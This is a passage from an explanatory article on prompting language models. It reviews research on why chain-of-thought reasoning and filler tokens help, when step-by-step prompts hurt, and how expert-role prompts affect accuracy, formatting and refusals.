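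Qu (*Primitives and Paths*, 2026) argues that the dispute has no general answer, because the effect of reinforcement learning depends on what the base model can do. If the model sometimes produces a complete solution, rewards can make it do so more often. If it can perform each step but rarely combines them, the obstacle is composition. If it lacks some of the steps, it must first learn them. Qu studied this using artificial tasks and three small models.

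The best AI systems have now surpassed every author in their training data. Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2024 that cancelling errors gives no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic published a proof, made with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. A vote could not have produced this proof, because no mathematician had one. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each logical step.

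An OpenAI model proved a weaker version of the hypothesis in October. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, the mathematician Jonathan Keating says he saw in that proof many ideas that people had tried but never managed to put together. This resembles the third route, combining knowledge from several experts. His first impression of the full proof, however, was that it was completely different.

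## Why asking for step-by-step work helped, and when it still does

In the experiment with invented facts, Abreu and colleagues' network combined two experts' knowledge far better when it first wrote out the fact linking them. Researchers have prompted language models for such intermediate steps since 2022, an approach called chain-of-thought prompting. It became the standard way to make a model reason, and developers later trained models to produce the steps without a prompt asking for them.

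### Eight worked examples, then one sentence

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Wang and colleagues put eight arithmetic questions with worked answers before the question the model had to solve. In their illustration, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. After an example that gave only a final answer, the model answered 27. After a worked example, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, worked examples raised the score of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model from 17.9% to 56.9%.

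The gains appeared only in models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than when they were given ordinary examples. Scores on problems that needed a single operation improved very little or not at all.

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, got much of the benefit without examples. They began the model's answer with "Let's think step by step" and let it continue. They then added a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is" to make it state a result. Their main model was a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had post-trained to follow instructions, and it always chose the most probable next word. The table shows its scores on GSM8K and on MultiArith, a set of easier multi-step problems.

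| Prompt | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 17.7% | 10.4% |
| Eight examples with bare answers | 33.8% | 15.6% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 78.7% | 40.7% |
| Eight examples with worked answers | 93.0% | 48.7% |

They also tried other openings on MultiArith:

| Opening of the answer | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Let's think step by step. | 78.7% |
| Let's think like a detective step by step. | 70.3% |
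| Let's think | 57.5% |
| The answer is after the proof. | 45.7% |
| Don't think. Just feel. | 18.8% |
| Let's think step by step but reach an incorrect answer. | 18.7% |
| None | 17.7% |
| Abrakadabra! | 15.5% |
| It's a beautiful day. | 13.1% |
| By using the fact that the earth is round, | 9.3% |

Openings that invited reasoning raised the score, though by very different amounts, and irrelevant remarks did not. Adding a detective role lowered the score. An opening that asked for steps but also for an incorrect answer barely raised the score, so the benefit depends on what the model writes in those steps.

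Some of the reported gains did not come from reasoning. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several facts to answer, asking for steps raised the score from 12.7% to 54.8%. But when Kojima and colleagues changed only the phrase that asked for the final answer, the model scored 54.3% without steps and 52.3% with them. The original phrase had apparently failed to get usable answers. The same change made little difference to the gain on MultiArith, where the score still rose from 22.7% to 79.3%.

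### Joining facts that the training text kept apart

Writing out steps gives a model no new information about the world, so it isn't obvious why doing so helps. In *Why think step by step?*, Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) propose that steps join facts that rarely appear together in the training text. Their example is a question about the climate of France's capital. An encyclopedia's page on France names the capital, and its page on Paris describes the climate, but few pages do both. A model that first writes "the capital of France is Paris" can then use what it learned from each page.

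A small calculation shows the size of the effect. Let A mean that a town is on the coast, B that it has a harbour and C that it has a fish market. Suppose half of all towns are on the coast. Of the coastal towns, 90% have a harbour, compared with 20% of the others. Of the towns with a harbour, 80% have a fish market, compared with 10% of those without. Suppose also that if we already know whether a town has a harbour, knowing whether it is on the coast doesn't help us predict whether it has a fish market. The training text contains many passages about coasts and harbours and many about harbours and markets, but none about coasts and markets.

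The chance that a coastal town has a fish market is

P(C | A) = P(C | B) × P(B | A) + P(C | not B) × P(not B | A) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73

A model that has never seen A and C together and has to answer at once might guess the share of all towns that have a fish market. Since 55% of towns have a harbour, this share is 0.8 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.485. The guess is almost 25 percentage points too low, although the model has learned every number needed for the right answer.

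A model that writes steps follows one possibility in each attempt instead of carrying out this sum. In 90% of attempts it writes that the town has a harbour and gives the market a chance of 0.8. In the other 10% it writes that there is no harbour and gives 0.1. The average over many attempts is 0.73, but every single attempt is wrong, and one in ten is badly wrong. Prystawski and colleagues therefore averaged ten attempts in their experiments, and they suggest that repeating the chain is most useful when the links between facts are only moderately strong.

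They proved that going through the intermediate facts reduces this bias when the facts form a simple chain. In the theorem, a network that has never seen two facts together gives every answer equal probability, so here it would guess 0.5. Trained networks tended towards the overall rate instead, and the theorem does not explain why.

The researchers built ten artificial worlds, each with 100 yes-or-no variables that influenced one another, and trained a small network on a million samples from each. Each sample showed only a cluster of neighbouring variables, and 25 strongly related pairs never appeared together. The researchers then asked the network for the probability of one member of such a pair, given the other. It did better when it first wrote the values of the variables in between. It did about as well when it chose which variables to write, but writing irrelevant variables did not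 help.

The benefit also depended on the training data. Steps made little difference when each sample showed nearly every variable. When the clusters contained variables that had little influence on one another, the network never learned reliable links that it could join step by step. It answered almost perfectly without steps when two variables were strongly related and it had seen them together.

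Saying that direct answers fall back to the overall rate is a simplification. The fallback was clearest in networks trained on unrelated clusters. Networks trained on true neighbours gave direct answers much further from the overall rates, so they had probably learned something about the missing pairs without writing any steps.

### More steps than the network has layers

The other main explanation is that writing out steps lets the model do more calculations in sequence. Language models are usually transformers, which produce each word by passing numbers through a fixed number of layers. A layer can do many calculations in parallel, but a calculation that depends on another's result has to happen in a later layer. A 50-layer network that answers immediately can therefore do at most 50 layers of work in sequence. If it first writes 200 words, each word goes back in at the first layer, so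 the sequence can run through about 10,000 layers.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how the number of steps a transformer writes out changes which problems it can solve. In the table, n is the length of the input.

| Steps written | Problems an idealized transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only those that split into parts it can do side by side |
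| About log n | Perhaps slightly more |
| About n | Any that require following a sequence while keeping track of a fixed number of possible states |
| Up to a fixed power of n, such as n² | All those that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps of this kind |

Without intermediate steps, for example, no transformer of fixed depth can always tell from a large map of one-way streets whether a route leads from one point to another. For an input of 1,000 words, log n steps is only about 10, and Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete reasoning problem where so few would help. The limits rest on standard conjectures about computation. The positive results prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

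In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested the theory on a problem that is hard to shortcut. An object has 60 possible orientations, and the network has to work out its final orientation after a list of rotations. The order of the rotations matters, unlike turns of a dial, which can be added up in any order, so that a network can do much of that work in parallel. The simplest method is to write down the orientation after every rotation.

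Small networks that learned to write down the orientation after every rotation were right every time, for lists of up to 128 rotations. Networks without written steps began to fail after about 8 rotations with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight. A four-layer network that wrote down only every second orientation, or fewer, did no better than chance.

### Dots in place of words

If written steps help by adding computation, meaningless text might help just as much, because the network does calculations at every word, meaningful or not. Wei and colleagues had PaLM and another Google model write a row of dots, the same length as the equation needed to solve the problem, before answering. The models did about as well as they did without steps. In 2023, other researchers found that dots didn't help Claude 2 or GPT-3.5 either.

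A model can be trained to use filler text, such as a row of dots, to work out an answer. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a four-layer network to determine whether any three items in a list add up to zero, counting only the last digit of each sum. With dots between the list and the answer, it was always right. Without them it did far worse, even after five times as much training. The dots help because the network can add a different pair of items at each dot, all at the same time. But ordinary step-by-step solutions were not enough to teach it to use the dots, and it learned to do so only when its training also included solutions that split the work in this way.

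Filler dots cannot replace written steps that depend on one another. Each dot is known in advance, so it gives the model's first layer no new result to build on. Merrill and Sabharwal later proved in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) that filler lets an idealized transformer solve every problem in a class that can be solved in parallel, and none outside it. Filler adds only parallel computation, while written steps can also add sequential computation.

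Large models have since begun to benefit from filler without special training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) tested this on DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, two Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. The prompts contained five examples with filler, and the models had to answer without writing any reasoning.

| Task | DeepSeek V3, without → with filler | Kimi K2, without → with filler |
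|---|---|---|
| Add a number to a remembered fact (Mozart's age at death plus 93) | 54% → 72% | not reported |
| Add two remembered facts (two atomic numbers) | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Give the last letter of a name found through another fact | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Solve a short system of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

Dots, counting and the alphabet worked about equally well as filler. Filler placed before the question did not help, which makes sense because the model processes text in order and can't work on a question it hasn't reached. That result also makes it unlikely that the dots helped simply by prompting a more careful style.

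Brauer and colleagues then read intermediate results from the network's state at the dots. When the model had to add two facts, the first appeared early in the row of dots, the second later, and the sum just before the answer. In wrong answers, both facts were usually there but the sum was missing. To test whether the model used these results, they copied the state at the dots from one system of equations into another. This changed the answer 35% of the time, but the model gave the other system's answer in only 6% of cases.

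With written steps, each result appeared in the network's state just before the model wrote it. With dots, the results formed in the same order of layers as when the model answered at once, but across more positions. This fits the theory that filler adds width, and it explains how dots could double a score on equations that need several steps, because the sequence was short enough for the existing layers. Filler was not enough for longer sequences. He and colleagues gave Qwen3 models, including one with 32 billion parameters, the rotation problem in words. With its full chain of thought, the largest model solved 62% of problems with four rotations. When they replaced the chain with filler of the same length, no model scored above 3%.

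### Telling these explanations apart from imitation

A request for steps or a worked example might also improve the answer by leading the model to imitate careful people, since people who show their working may be more careful than those who give only an answer.

The best evidence against this as the main explanation comes from another test by Wei and colleagues, which kept the working in the examples but moved it after the answer. The examples still looked like the work of someone careful, yet the models did no better than with examples that gave only answers. If the working had helped by identifying a careful author or by activating relevant knowledge, its position should have mattered less. The two artificial experiments also provide evidence against it. Written steps produced large gains in Prystawski and colleagues' worlds and on the rotation lists, even though neither contained careful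 or careless authors.

Selecting a kind of text probably still helps start the steps. In ordinary text, "Let's think step by step" is more likely to introduce a worked solution than a bare number, so a model that predicts text will tend to write a worked solution. The steps in that solution then improve the answer. A model imitating a poor author can still write poor steps, which may explain the result for the opening that asked for an incorrect answer.

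Joining facts and adding computation are harder to separate, because a real problem often needs both. The artificial experiments separate them by removing one obstacle at a time, and written steps overcame the one that remained. Prystawski and colleagues' network answered directly about pairs of variables it had seen together, so it had enough layers and lacked only data on the other pairs. During training, He and colleagues gave their networks the correct orientation after every rotation, so the only obstacle left was too few layers.

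He and colleagues' evidence from large models is less specific. They let four open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters write a chain of thought for competition mathematics problems, then replaced the chain with filler and made the models answer immediately. Accuracy fell by 52 to 60 percentage points on MATH500, and the largest model's accuracy fell by 82 points on one year's AIME problems. Shuffling the chain's sentences changed accuracy by less than five points, but shuffling its words and word pieces lowered accuracy as much as removing the chain.

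The first shuffle shows why the large falls are hard to interpret. A finished chain usually states the answer, and the model only has to find that sentence and copy it. Deleting the chain therefore deletes the answer too, whichever way the steps had helped to produce it. The experiments with shortened chains are more informative. The first quarter of the largest model's chain contained the right answer to only 16% of the AIME problems, and the first three quarters contained it for 68%. So the model usually did not have an answer from the start that it then wrote a justification for. (A model can depend on its written steps even if they leave out some of the reasons for its answer.)

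### Mostly mathematics and logic

In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) collected 1,218 comparisons between step-by-step and direct answers from 110 research papers. Working in steps raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on tasks that involve manipulating symbols, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, the average score was 56.8% with steps and 56.1% without. Even this small gain overstates the benefit of steps, because they take more computation, and a fair comparison would let the direct method use as much, for instance by taking a vote among several answers.

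Their own tests of 14 models on 20 sets of questions showed the same pattern. The largest gain on GSM8K was 66.9 points, while questions about common sense, language and reading comprehension gained little or nothing. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, up to 95% of the gain came from items with an equals sign in the question or the model's output.

The equals sign is a rough marker, since a model may write one because it is working step by step, but another experiment supports the conclusion. Sprague and colleagues had models turn each problem into a formal plan, such as a short computer program, and then compared three ways of getting an answer from it. On many tests, answering immediately after making the plan gave only part of the benefit. Carrying out the plan in written steps did better, and having a program execute it exactly did better still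 in most cases.

This fits the computation account more closely than the account based on joining facts. If the main difficulty were connecting knowledge learned in different places, steps should also help with questions that combine several facts. Ten of the 14 models did improve significantly on StrategyQA, which was designed to reward breaking a question into parts, but there was no overall gain on MuSiQue, whose questions also link several facts. Large models may join two familiar facts without writing anything down, as DeepSeek V3 often did with the letters of city names.

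A model that can run code should use it for long calculations, because each step of arithmetic it writes out is another chance to make a mistake.

### Where steps make answers worse

Asking for steps can also make answers worse. In Kojima and colleagues' tests, it lowered the score on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, from 68.8% to 64.6%. On a question about what is necessary for getting in shape, the model listed exercise, diet and sleep, then chose three of the five options although only one was allowed. In arithmetic, it sometimes reached the right answer, then continued and changed it to a wrong one.

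Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) looked for failures more systematically in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*. They tested models on six tasks from psychology in which deliberation makes people perform worse. Working step by step also made models much worse at three of them: learning the hidden pattern behind strings of letters, recognizing faces, and learning categories that have exceptions. Results on the other three were mixed. Putting such patterns into words may lead a model to settle on a simple rule that misses part of the pattern.

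The largest drop was on the strings of letters, where o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, scored 36.3 percentage points lower than GPT-4o answering directly. Because these are different models, the written reasoning may not account for the whole gap.

### Models that reason without being asked

Asking a model for steps can only help if it would not have written them anyway. Suppose a model gets 80% of a set of problems right when it works through them and 20% when it answers at once. If it shows its working 5% of the time by default, a prompt that makes it do so every time raises its score from 23% to 80%. If it already shows its working 98% of the time, the same prompt raises its score from 78.8% to 80%.

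Post-training has made most models more likely to work step by step without being asked. According to Sprague and colleagues, ChatGPT and Llama 3.1 did this by default on reasoning problems in 2024. Reasoning models go further because reinforcement learning has trained them to write long chains of thought unprompted.

*Prompting Science Report 2* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, June 2025) used difficult science questions to test whether asking models to think step by step still helps. Models without built-in reasoning generally improved a little on average, but some got questions wrong that they answered correctly without the request. Reasoning models improved little or not at all, and took 20–80% longer to answer.

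The steps themselves still matter. The models that lost 52 to 82 points when He and colleagues removed their chains of thought were reasoning models, and the researchers' theorems apply to any transformer of fixed depth, however it was trained. Reinforcement learning can teach a network to write better steps, but the network still needs them for problems that require more sequential work than its layers allow.

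Asking for steps is therefore still useful when something stops the model from reasoning by default, such as a setting that turns reasoning off to save time or a required format that allows only a single letter or number. The prompt should then leave room for the working before the answer. Asking for the answer first and an explanation afterwards gave no benefit in Wei and colleagues' test.

For reasoning models, the more useful choice is how long the model may reason, which many developers now offer as a setting. Too small a token budget can remove the benefit of reasoning. On the rotation problem, a chain of thought began to help the Qwen3 models only at 512 tokens. With at most 2,048 tokens, the largest model's accuracy fell from 62% for four rotations to 7.5% for twelve. A larger budget does not guarantee success, since no model solved more than 7.5% of the longer problems even with its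 full chain.

Some jobs need no step-by-step reasoning. He and colleagues cite Jev, a model released in September 2026 that answers in a single pass and is meant for sorting messages, extracting information and similar decisions. If one pass is enough, a reasoning model takes longer to reach the same answer. We can't predict from the theory which everyday tasks these are, because nobody has calculated the limit of a single pass for most of them. The practical test is to run the same questions with and without reasoning and compare the scores.

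## Expert roles on questions with a right answer

Prompting guides often advise users to start with a line such as "You are an expert in biology". Asking for step-by-step reasoning changes how a model works on a problem, but this line only describes who is answering. If it makes answers more accurate, the natural explanation is selection, in which the model imitates a more knowledgeable author. Questions with one right answer test this well because an expert tone doesn't improve the score.

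### The first reports of gains

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *ExpertPrompting*, had GPT-3.5 invent a distinguished expert for each of 52,000 varied instructions and then answer as that expert. The expert answers were rated better 48.5% of the time, but the rating covered helpfulness and relevance as well as accuracy, so it is weak evidence about accuracy alone. *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024) reports a trial of the same technique on reasoning tests, where the average gain was only 1% and could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.21).

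Salewski and colleagues (2023) also had models answer factual questions as various experts. But Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, point out that this study had no control condition without a role. It can therefore show that one role works better than another, but not that either works better than no role.

*Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting* (Kong, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) reported the largest gains. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 twelve reasoning tests. For arithmetic, they told the model that it was an excellent mathematics teacher who always taught problems correctly. They then added a reply accepting the role, chosen from several that GPT-3.5 had written. With a role, the model did better on ten tests and about equally well on the other two, where it already scored above 97%. The table shows seven of the twelve tests.

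| Test | No role | "Let's think step by step" | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of words | 23.8% | 53.2% | 84.2% |
| Following coin flips | 55.2% | 98.8% | 89.4% |
| Tracking swapped objects | 38.7% | 73.5% | 67.7% |
| AQuA (algebra) | 53.5% | 53.9% | 63.8% |
| SVAMP (word problems) | 75.3% | 76.3% | 83.8% |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 76.0% | 79.6% | 78.2% |
| CommonsenseQA | 74.5% | 68.8% | 77.2% |

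GPT-3.5 wrote out steps by default on all twelve tests except the first three. The role raised its score by an average of 41 points on those three and 3 points on the other nine. Kong and colleagues concluded that a role can act as an implicit request for step-by-step work.

The wording of their prompts supports this. For the swapped objects, the model played a recorder who would "fully record the whole process", which is close to asking for steps. For the coin flips, it played the coin, a role that involves no expertise. Most of the gain on these tests therefore came from room to compute and a clearer task description.

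The gains of 10.3 points on AQuA and 8.5 on SVAMP are harder to explain this way, because GPT-3.5 already wrote steps on both. In one of the paper's examples, the model without a role added 3 inches to a height of 4 feet and got 7 inches. As a teacher, it converted the feet to inches first. It may have been imitating a more careful author, or it may have written smaller steps because it was explaining the problem to a student, and the experiment can't show which.

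### 162 roles and no general gain

A much broader test found no such benefit for factual questions. In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) collected 162 roles, of which 112 were occupations and the rest relationships such as mother or friend. The 2024 version tests nine post-trained models from four families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, on 2,410 multiple-choice questions from 26 MMLU subjects. Some prompts assigned the role to the model ("You are a lawyer"), others assigned it to the person the model was talking to ("You are talking to a lawyer"), and the control contained only the question.

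No role did significantly better than the control. Most made no significant difference, and some lowered accuracy. Two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 72 billion parameters, were insensitive to all 162 roles. More of the roles lowered accuracy in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 than in smaller models.

Matching the role to the subject raised accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points over an unmatched role, or one more right answer in 250 questions. Two other results are also evidence against selection by expertise. Prompts that told the model it was talking to someone in the role did slightly better than prompts that gave the model the role. Interpersonal roles from work and school also did slightly better than occupations, even though an occupation more directly indicates what someone knows.

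Zheng and colleagues then tested whether a program could choose a good role for each question. Using the right answers to pick the best of the 162 roles for each question gave a much higher score. Without the answers, they tried choosing the role whose wording was most similar to the question, predicting the question's subject (with 78.1% accuracy) and using the best role for that subject, and training a classifier to predict which roles would succeed. Most of these methods were only marginally better than picking a role at random, and for Qwen they were worse.

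The high score from picking the best role for each question with the right answers in hand doesn't prove that any role suited its question, because a role can lead to the right answer by luck. Suppose a model guesses among four options, and guesses again each time its role changes. The chance that at least one of ten roles leads to the right answer is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94%, and with 162 roles it is almost certain. Real answers under different roles are far from independent, but picking the best role afterwards still counts lucky guesses as successes.

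Roles change answers more than ordinary rewording does. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, gave seven models 162 roles and, as a control, 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant". Results varied more between the roles than between the paraphrases for every model and every set of questions. On factual questions, however, giving a model a role doesn't reliably make its answers more accurate.

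### What an expert role ought to do

Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues set out three requirements for how roles should affect accuracy, and a way to measure each:

1. An expert in the subject should do at least as well as the model with no role. The measure is accuracy with the role minus accuracy without it.
2. Irrelevant details, such as a name or a favourite colour, should make no difference. The measure is the same subtraction for the worst of the irrelevant roles.
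3. Relevant details should have the expected effect, so that a graduate does better than someone with only primary schooling. The measure is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the scores follow the expected order and −1 if they reverse it.

The tests covered nine post-trained models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families on 27 tasks with 21,575 questions, at temperature zero. Depending on the model and the kind of expert, the expert role did not significantly worsen performance on 78–100% of the tasks. In most of these cases it did not significantly improve it either. Llama 3.1 70B had the best result, improving on 37% of tasks when its role named a fairly specific field. When given very narrow expert roles, Gemma 2 27B got worse on 22% of tasks and improved on half as many.

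Expert roles that the researchers wrote in advance for each task had no significant effect on average. Significant gains came from roles that Gemma 2 27B wrote after reading each question, especially narrow ones such as an expert in "properties of the ceiling function". Such a role also gives a hint by naming the question's topic, so the improvement may come from specifying the problem. Comparing these roles with a plain statement of the topic would help settle this.

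Models often failed the second requirement. Giving the model a name or a favourite colour changed accuracy significantly, mostly for the worse, on 14% to 59% of tasks, and the largest drops were almost 30 percentage points. These figures use the worst result from twelve names or six colours, which makes a drop more likely by chance alone. But a separate analysis of all the irrelevant roles found that they lowered accuracy on average, so the effect is real. Larger models were no more robust to irrelevant roles.

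On the third requirement, accuracy rose by 0.7 percentage points for each extra level of education, 0.8 for each step towards a narrower specialism and 0.2 for each step closer to the subject of the question. All three effects were in the expected direction but very small.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues tried three fixes. The first stated the requirements in the prompt, for example that irrelevant details must not affect the quality of the answer. The second had the model answer without a role and then revise its answer in the role. The third combined the two. All three generally made matters worse, but in the two models with 70 billion parameters or more, they reduced the harm from irrelevant details and preserved what benefit the expert roles had. A drawback of starting from an answer without a role is that it leaves less for the role to change.

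### Losses on knowledge, gains in format and refusal

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, tried to explain why some studies find that roles help and others that they hurt. They tested three ordinary post-trained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the larger Mixtral, and two small models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Their twelve roles included eight experts, a critic and a safety monitor. Each role came in three lengths, from about five tokens ("You are a mathematician") to about 150.

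A model that appears to be Qwen2.5-7B scored 71.6% on MMLU without a role, 68.0% with the shortest expert roles and 66.3% with the longest. The test has 14,042 questions, so the model answered more than 700 fewer correctly with the longest roles than with no role.

Long expert roles raised scores for writing, role-play, reasoning, science and information extraction on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part tasks that another model scores from 1 to 10. The answers had clearer formats and a tone better suited to the task. Scores fell for coding, mathematics and the humanities. On one safety test, the long safety-monitor role raised the share of harmful requests that the model refused from 53.2% to 70.9%, and the five-token version produced half of that increase.

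Hu and colleagues attribute the pattern to when a model learns each skill. In their account, a model learns facts in pre-training, and text that calls for instruction-following can interfere with recalling them. It learns habits of format, tone and refusal in post-training, and a role can strengthen those habits. This would explain why longer roles did more harm on MMLU and more good elsewhere. It also fits their finding that models trained more to follow system prompts lost more accuracy on MMLU and gained more in refusals.

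The explanation fits refusal best, because a safety-monitor role describes the behaviour it is meant to produce and so works as an instruction. But that result comes from only 79 requests, where the role raised the number of refusals from 42 to 56. All three safety tests also used requests that were harmful or flagged as potentially unsafe, so they don't measure how often the role leads a model to refuse harmless ones.

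The division between knowledge and habits is less convincing for the other tasks. Hu and colleagues count logical reasoning among the skills learned in pre-training when they explain the drop in mathematics scores, but they attribute the higher scores on MT-Bench's reasoning tasks to better formatting. Each MT-Bench category has only ten tasks, and the margins of error are often half a point or more, as large as many of the changes.

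### How much knowledge did the models lose?

The way Hu and colleagues scored MMLU casts doubt on the idea that a role damages recall. They gave each model five worked examples and a question, then compared the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D, so the model had no chance to reason or write out an answer. The table shows overall accuracy for the five models they reported in full.

| Model | No added role | Role matched to the subject | Average of all twelve roles |
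|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | 69.0% | 66.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | 58.4% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.4% | 46.3% | 49.1% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 53.1% | 50.5% | 49.5% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 52.6% | 34.4% | 35.1% |

Llama 3.1's accuracy on social science fell from 77.3% to 21.8%. A model that had lost all access to its knowledge would score about 25% by guessing. The lower score suggests that the role disrupted how the model turned its knowledge into an answer letter, for instance by making it favour one letter whatever the question. The model may have kept the knowledge and used it badly, like Maia-2 at a low rating.

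The role behind this collapse described a highly capable, helpful assistant, not an expert in social science. Hu and colleagues used the same role for a mixed group of subjects called "other". In Qwen2.5-7B, the true expert roles for science and the humanities left accuracy unchanged at 68.3% and 63.6%, and the whole loss in the table came from the two groups given the assistant role. But elsewhere the paper reports losses in all four groups, so it is unclear how much harm the expert roles themselves did.

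Part of the effect may come from changing the system prompt rather than from the role itself. Replacing Llama 3.1's default system prompt with an empty one, which assigns no role, lowered its accuracy from 68.4% to 64.0%.

On MT-Bench, by contrast, nearly any role raised the reasoning, coding and science scores of the two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, whether or not the role matched the task. Hu and colleagues suggest that any long, structured prompt triggers the reasoning these models learned from DeepSeek-R1. If so, the roles helped by making the models do more computation, much as they did for GPT-3.5 in Kong and colleagues' tests. A passage of the same length with no role in it would have been a useful control. But averaged over all eight categories, matched roles raised one model's score only from 6.51 to 6.73 and lowered the other's from 6.78 to 6.73, and both models did worse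 on MMLU.

Hu and colleagues built a system called PRISM to keep the benefits of roles without the losses. The model writes questions suited to each role and answers each question both with and without the role. It then compares each pair of answers twice, in both orders. If the answer written in the role wins both times, it becomes training data for a small set of extra weights, which learn to produce such answers with no role in the prompt. For each new question, a gate switches the extra weights on or off.

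The double comparison corrects a bias towards long answers. When Mistral-7B rated answers one at a time, it rated those it had written as a mathematician higher in 68 of 100 cases. An independent model scored Mistral's mathematics at 6.10 with that role and 9.05 without it. One question was how likely two dice are to total at least 3. Mistral correctly answered 35/36 without a role, but as a mathematician it counted nine outcomes with a total below 3, when there is only one.

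In Qwen2.5-7B, the gate switched the extra weights on for about 6% of MMLU questions and for 73–78% of the safety requests. Accuracy on MMLU stayed at 71.7%, while the average over all 15 test categories rose from 71.8 to 73.5. A matched role in the prompt had raised that average only to 72.2. PRISM therefore protects factual accuracy mainly by leaving the role out. Hu and colleagues trained PRISM only on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and they note that the size of its benefit in much larger models is untested.

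### Why a role adds no facts

A role such as "You are an expert in biology" is the same for every question in a test. It can't contain information that separates the right answer from the wrong ones, and it doesn't change the model's weights. At best it changes how the model uses what it has already learned. (A role written after reading the question is an exception, because it can contain a hint.)

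A role can also make a model write as if it had information it lacks. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains how with a simple game. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. A model learns from records that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew beforehand.

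The model becomes an excellent predictor. If the expert opens box 1, then

P(prize in 1 | box 1 opened) = P(box 1 opened | prize in 1) × P(prize in 1) / P(box 1 opened) = 1 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 1

Now suppose the model plays in the expert's place. It has no information about where the prize is, so it picks each box half the time, as the expert did overall. If it treats its own choice as though the expert had made it, the formula again gives a probability of 1 of finding the prize. The correct probability is still 0.5, because the choice was not based on any information about the boxes.

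More rounds don't always correct the mistake. In another example, a model imitates an expert who usually picks the best of five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. In one run, the model treated each of its own choices as further evidence that the machine it had chosen was the best, so it chose the same wrong machine in 19 of 20 rounds and won only five times. When the model did not count its own choices as evidence, it settled on the best machine in all three runs.

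Ortega and colleagues apply the argument to language models, whose training text comes from people who knew things they did not write down. A cardiologist who cites a trial has usually read about it. A model asked to write as a cardiologist may therefore predict that an exact figure or a reference comes next, even if it has not learned the right one. Once a figure is in the context, the model may continue as if an informed author had supplied it.

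The effect is small when the context reveals what the expert knew. Giving the model the trial report or the patient's notes should therefore help more than telling it that it is a cardiologist. Ortega and colleagues also describe remedying the problem in training by letting the model act and then showing it what the expert would have done at that point. Post-training that corrects a model's own answers is loosely similar, so it may have reduced the problem in today's assistants.

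Recent evidence that roles make models invent details is modest. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, compared eight models' answers to real users' requests with and without a role. In one example, a model writing a heart failure guideline as a cardiologist added a fabricated reference. Depending on the model, a role changed the score for avoiding unsupported details by between −2.5 and +0.9 percentage points. The decrease disappeared when they adjusted for the length of the answers, so roles seem to add unsupported details mainly by making answers longer. Ji and colleagues did not look the details up, so some of them may have been true.

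### Do assistants already answer as experts?

Expert roles may bring no general gain because post-training has already made the assistant an expert, so a role adds little. Luz de Araujo and colleagues argue that a good model should be competent without anyone asking it to be. Default competence could also explain why the "Professor Smith" prompt helped so much more on TruthfulQA with an older model.

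The earlier example of experts and non-experts also implies that a non-expert role should lower accuracy. If post-training has raised the expert's share to 95%, a clue that is eight times more likely to come from a non-expert should reduce that share to 70%, and accuracy from 88% to 78%. Yet Li and colleagues found that telling a model it was a weak student usually changed its accuracy by less than one point. A short role therefore appears to be a weak clue, whether it describes an expert or a non-expert. It may have been weak even before post-training, since people who know biology rarely start by saying they are experts in it. Or post-training may have taught assistants to give right answers whatever role they are playing.

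Running the same roles on a base model and its post-trained version would help separate these possibilities, especially if the prompts also included a stronger clue, such as a passage of real expert writing. The studies by Kong, Zheng, Luz de Araujo, Hu and their colleagues all used post-trained models. Low temperatures could also have hidden a small shift between authors, as in the chess example. Luz de Araujo and colleagues used a temperature of zero, and Hu and colleagues picked the most probable letter, which has the same effect.

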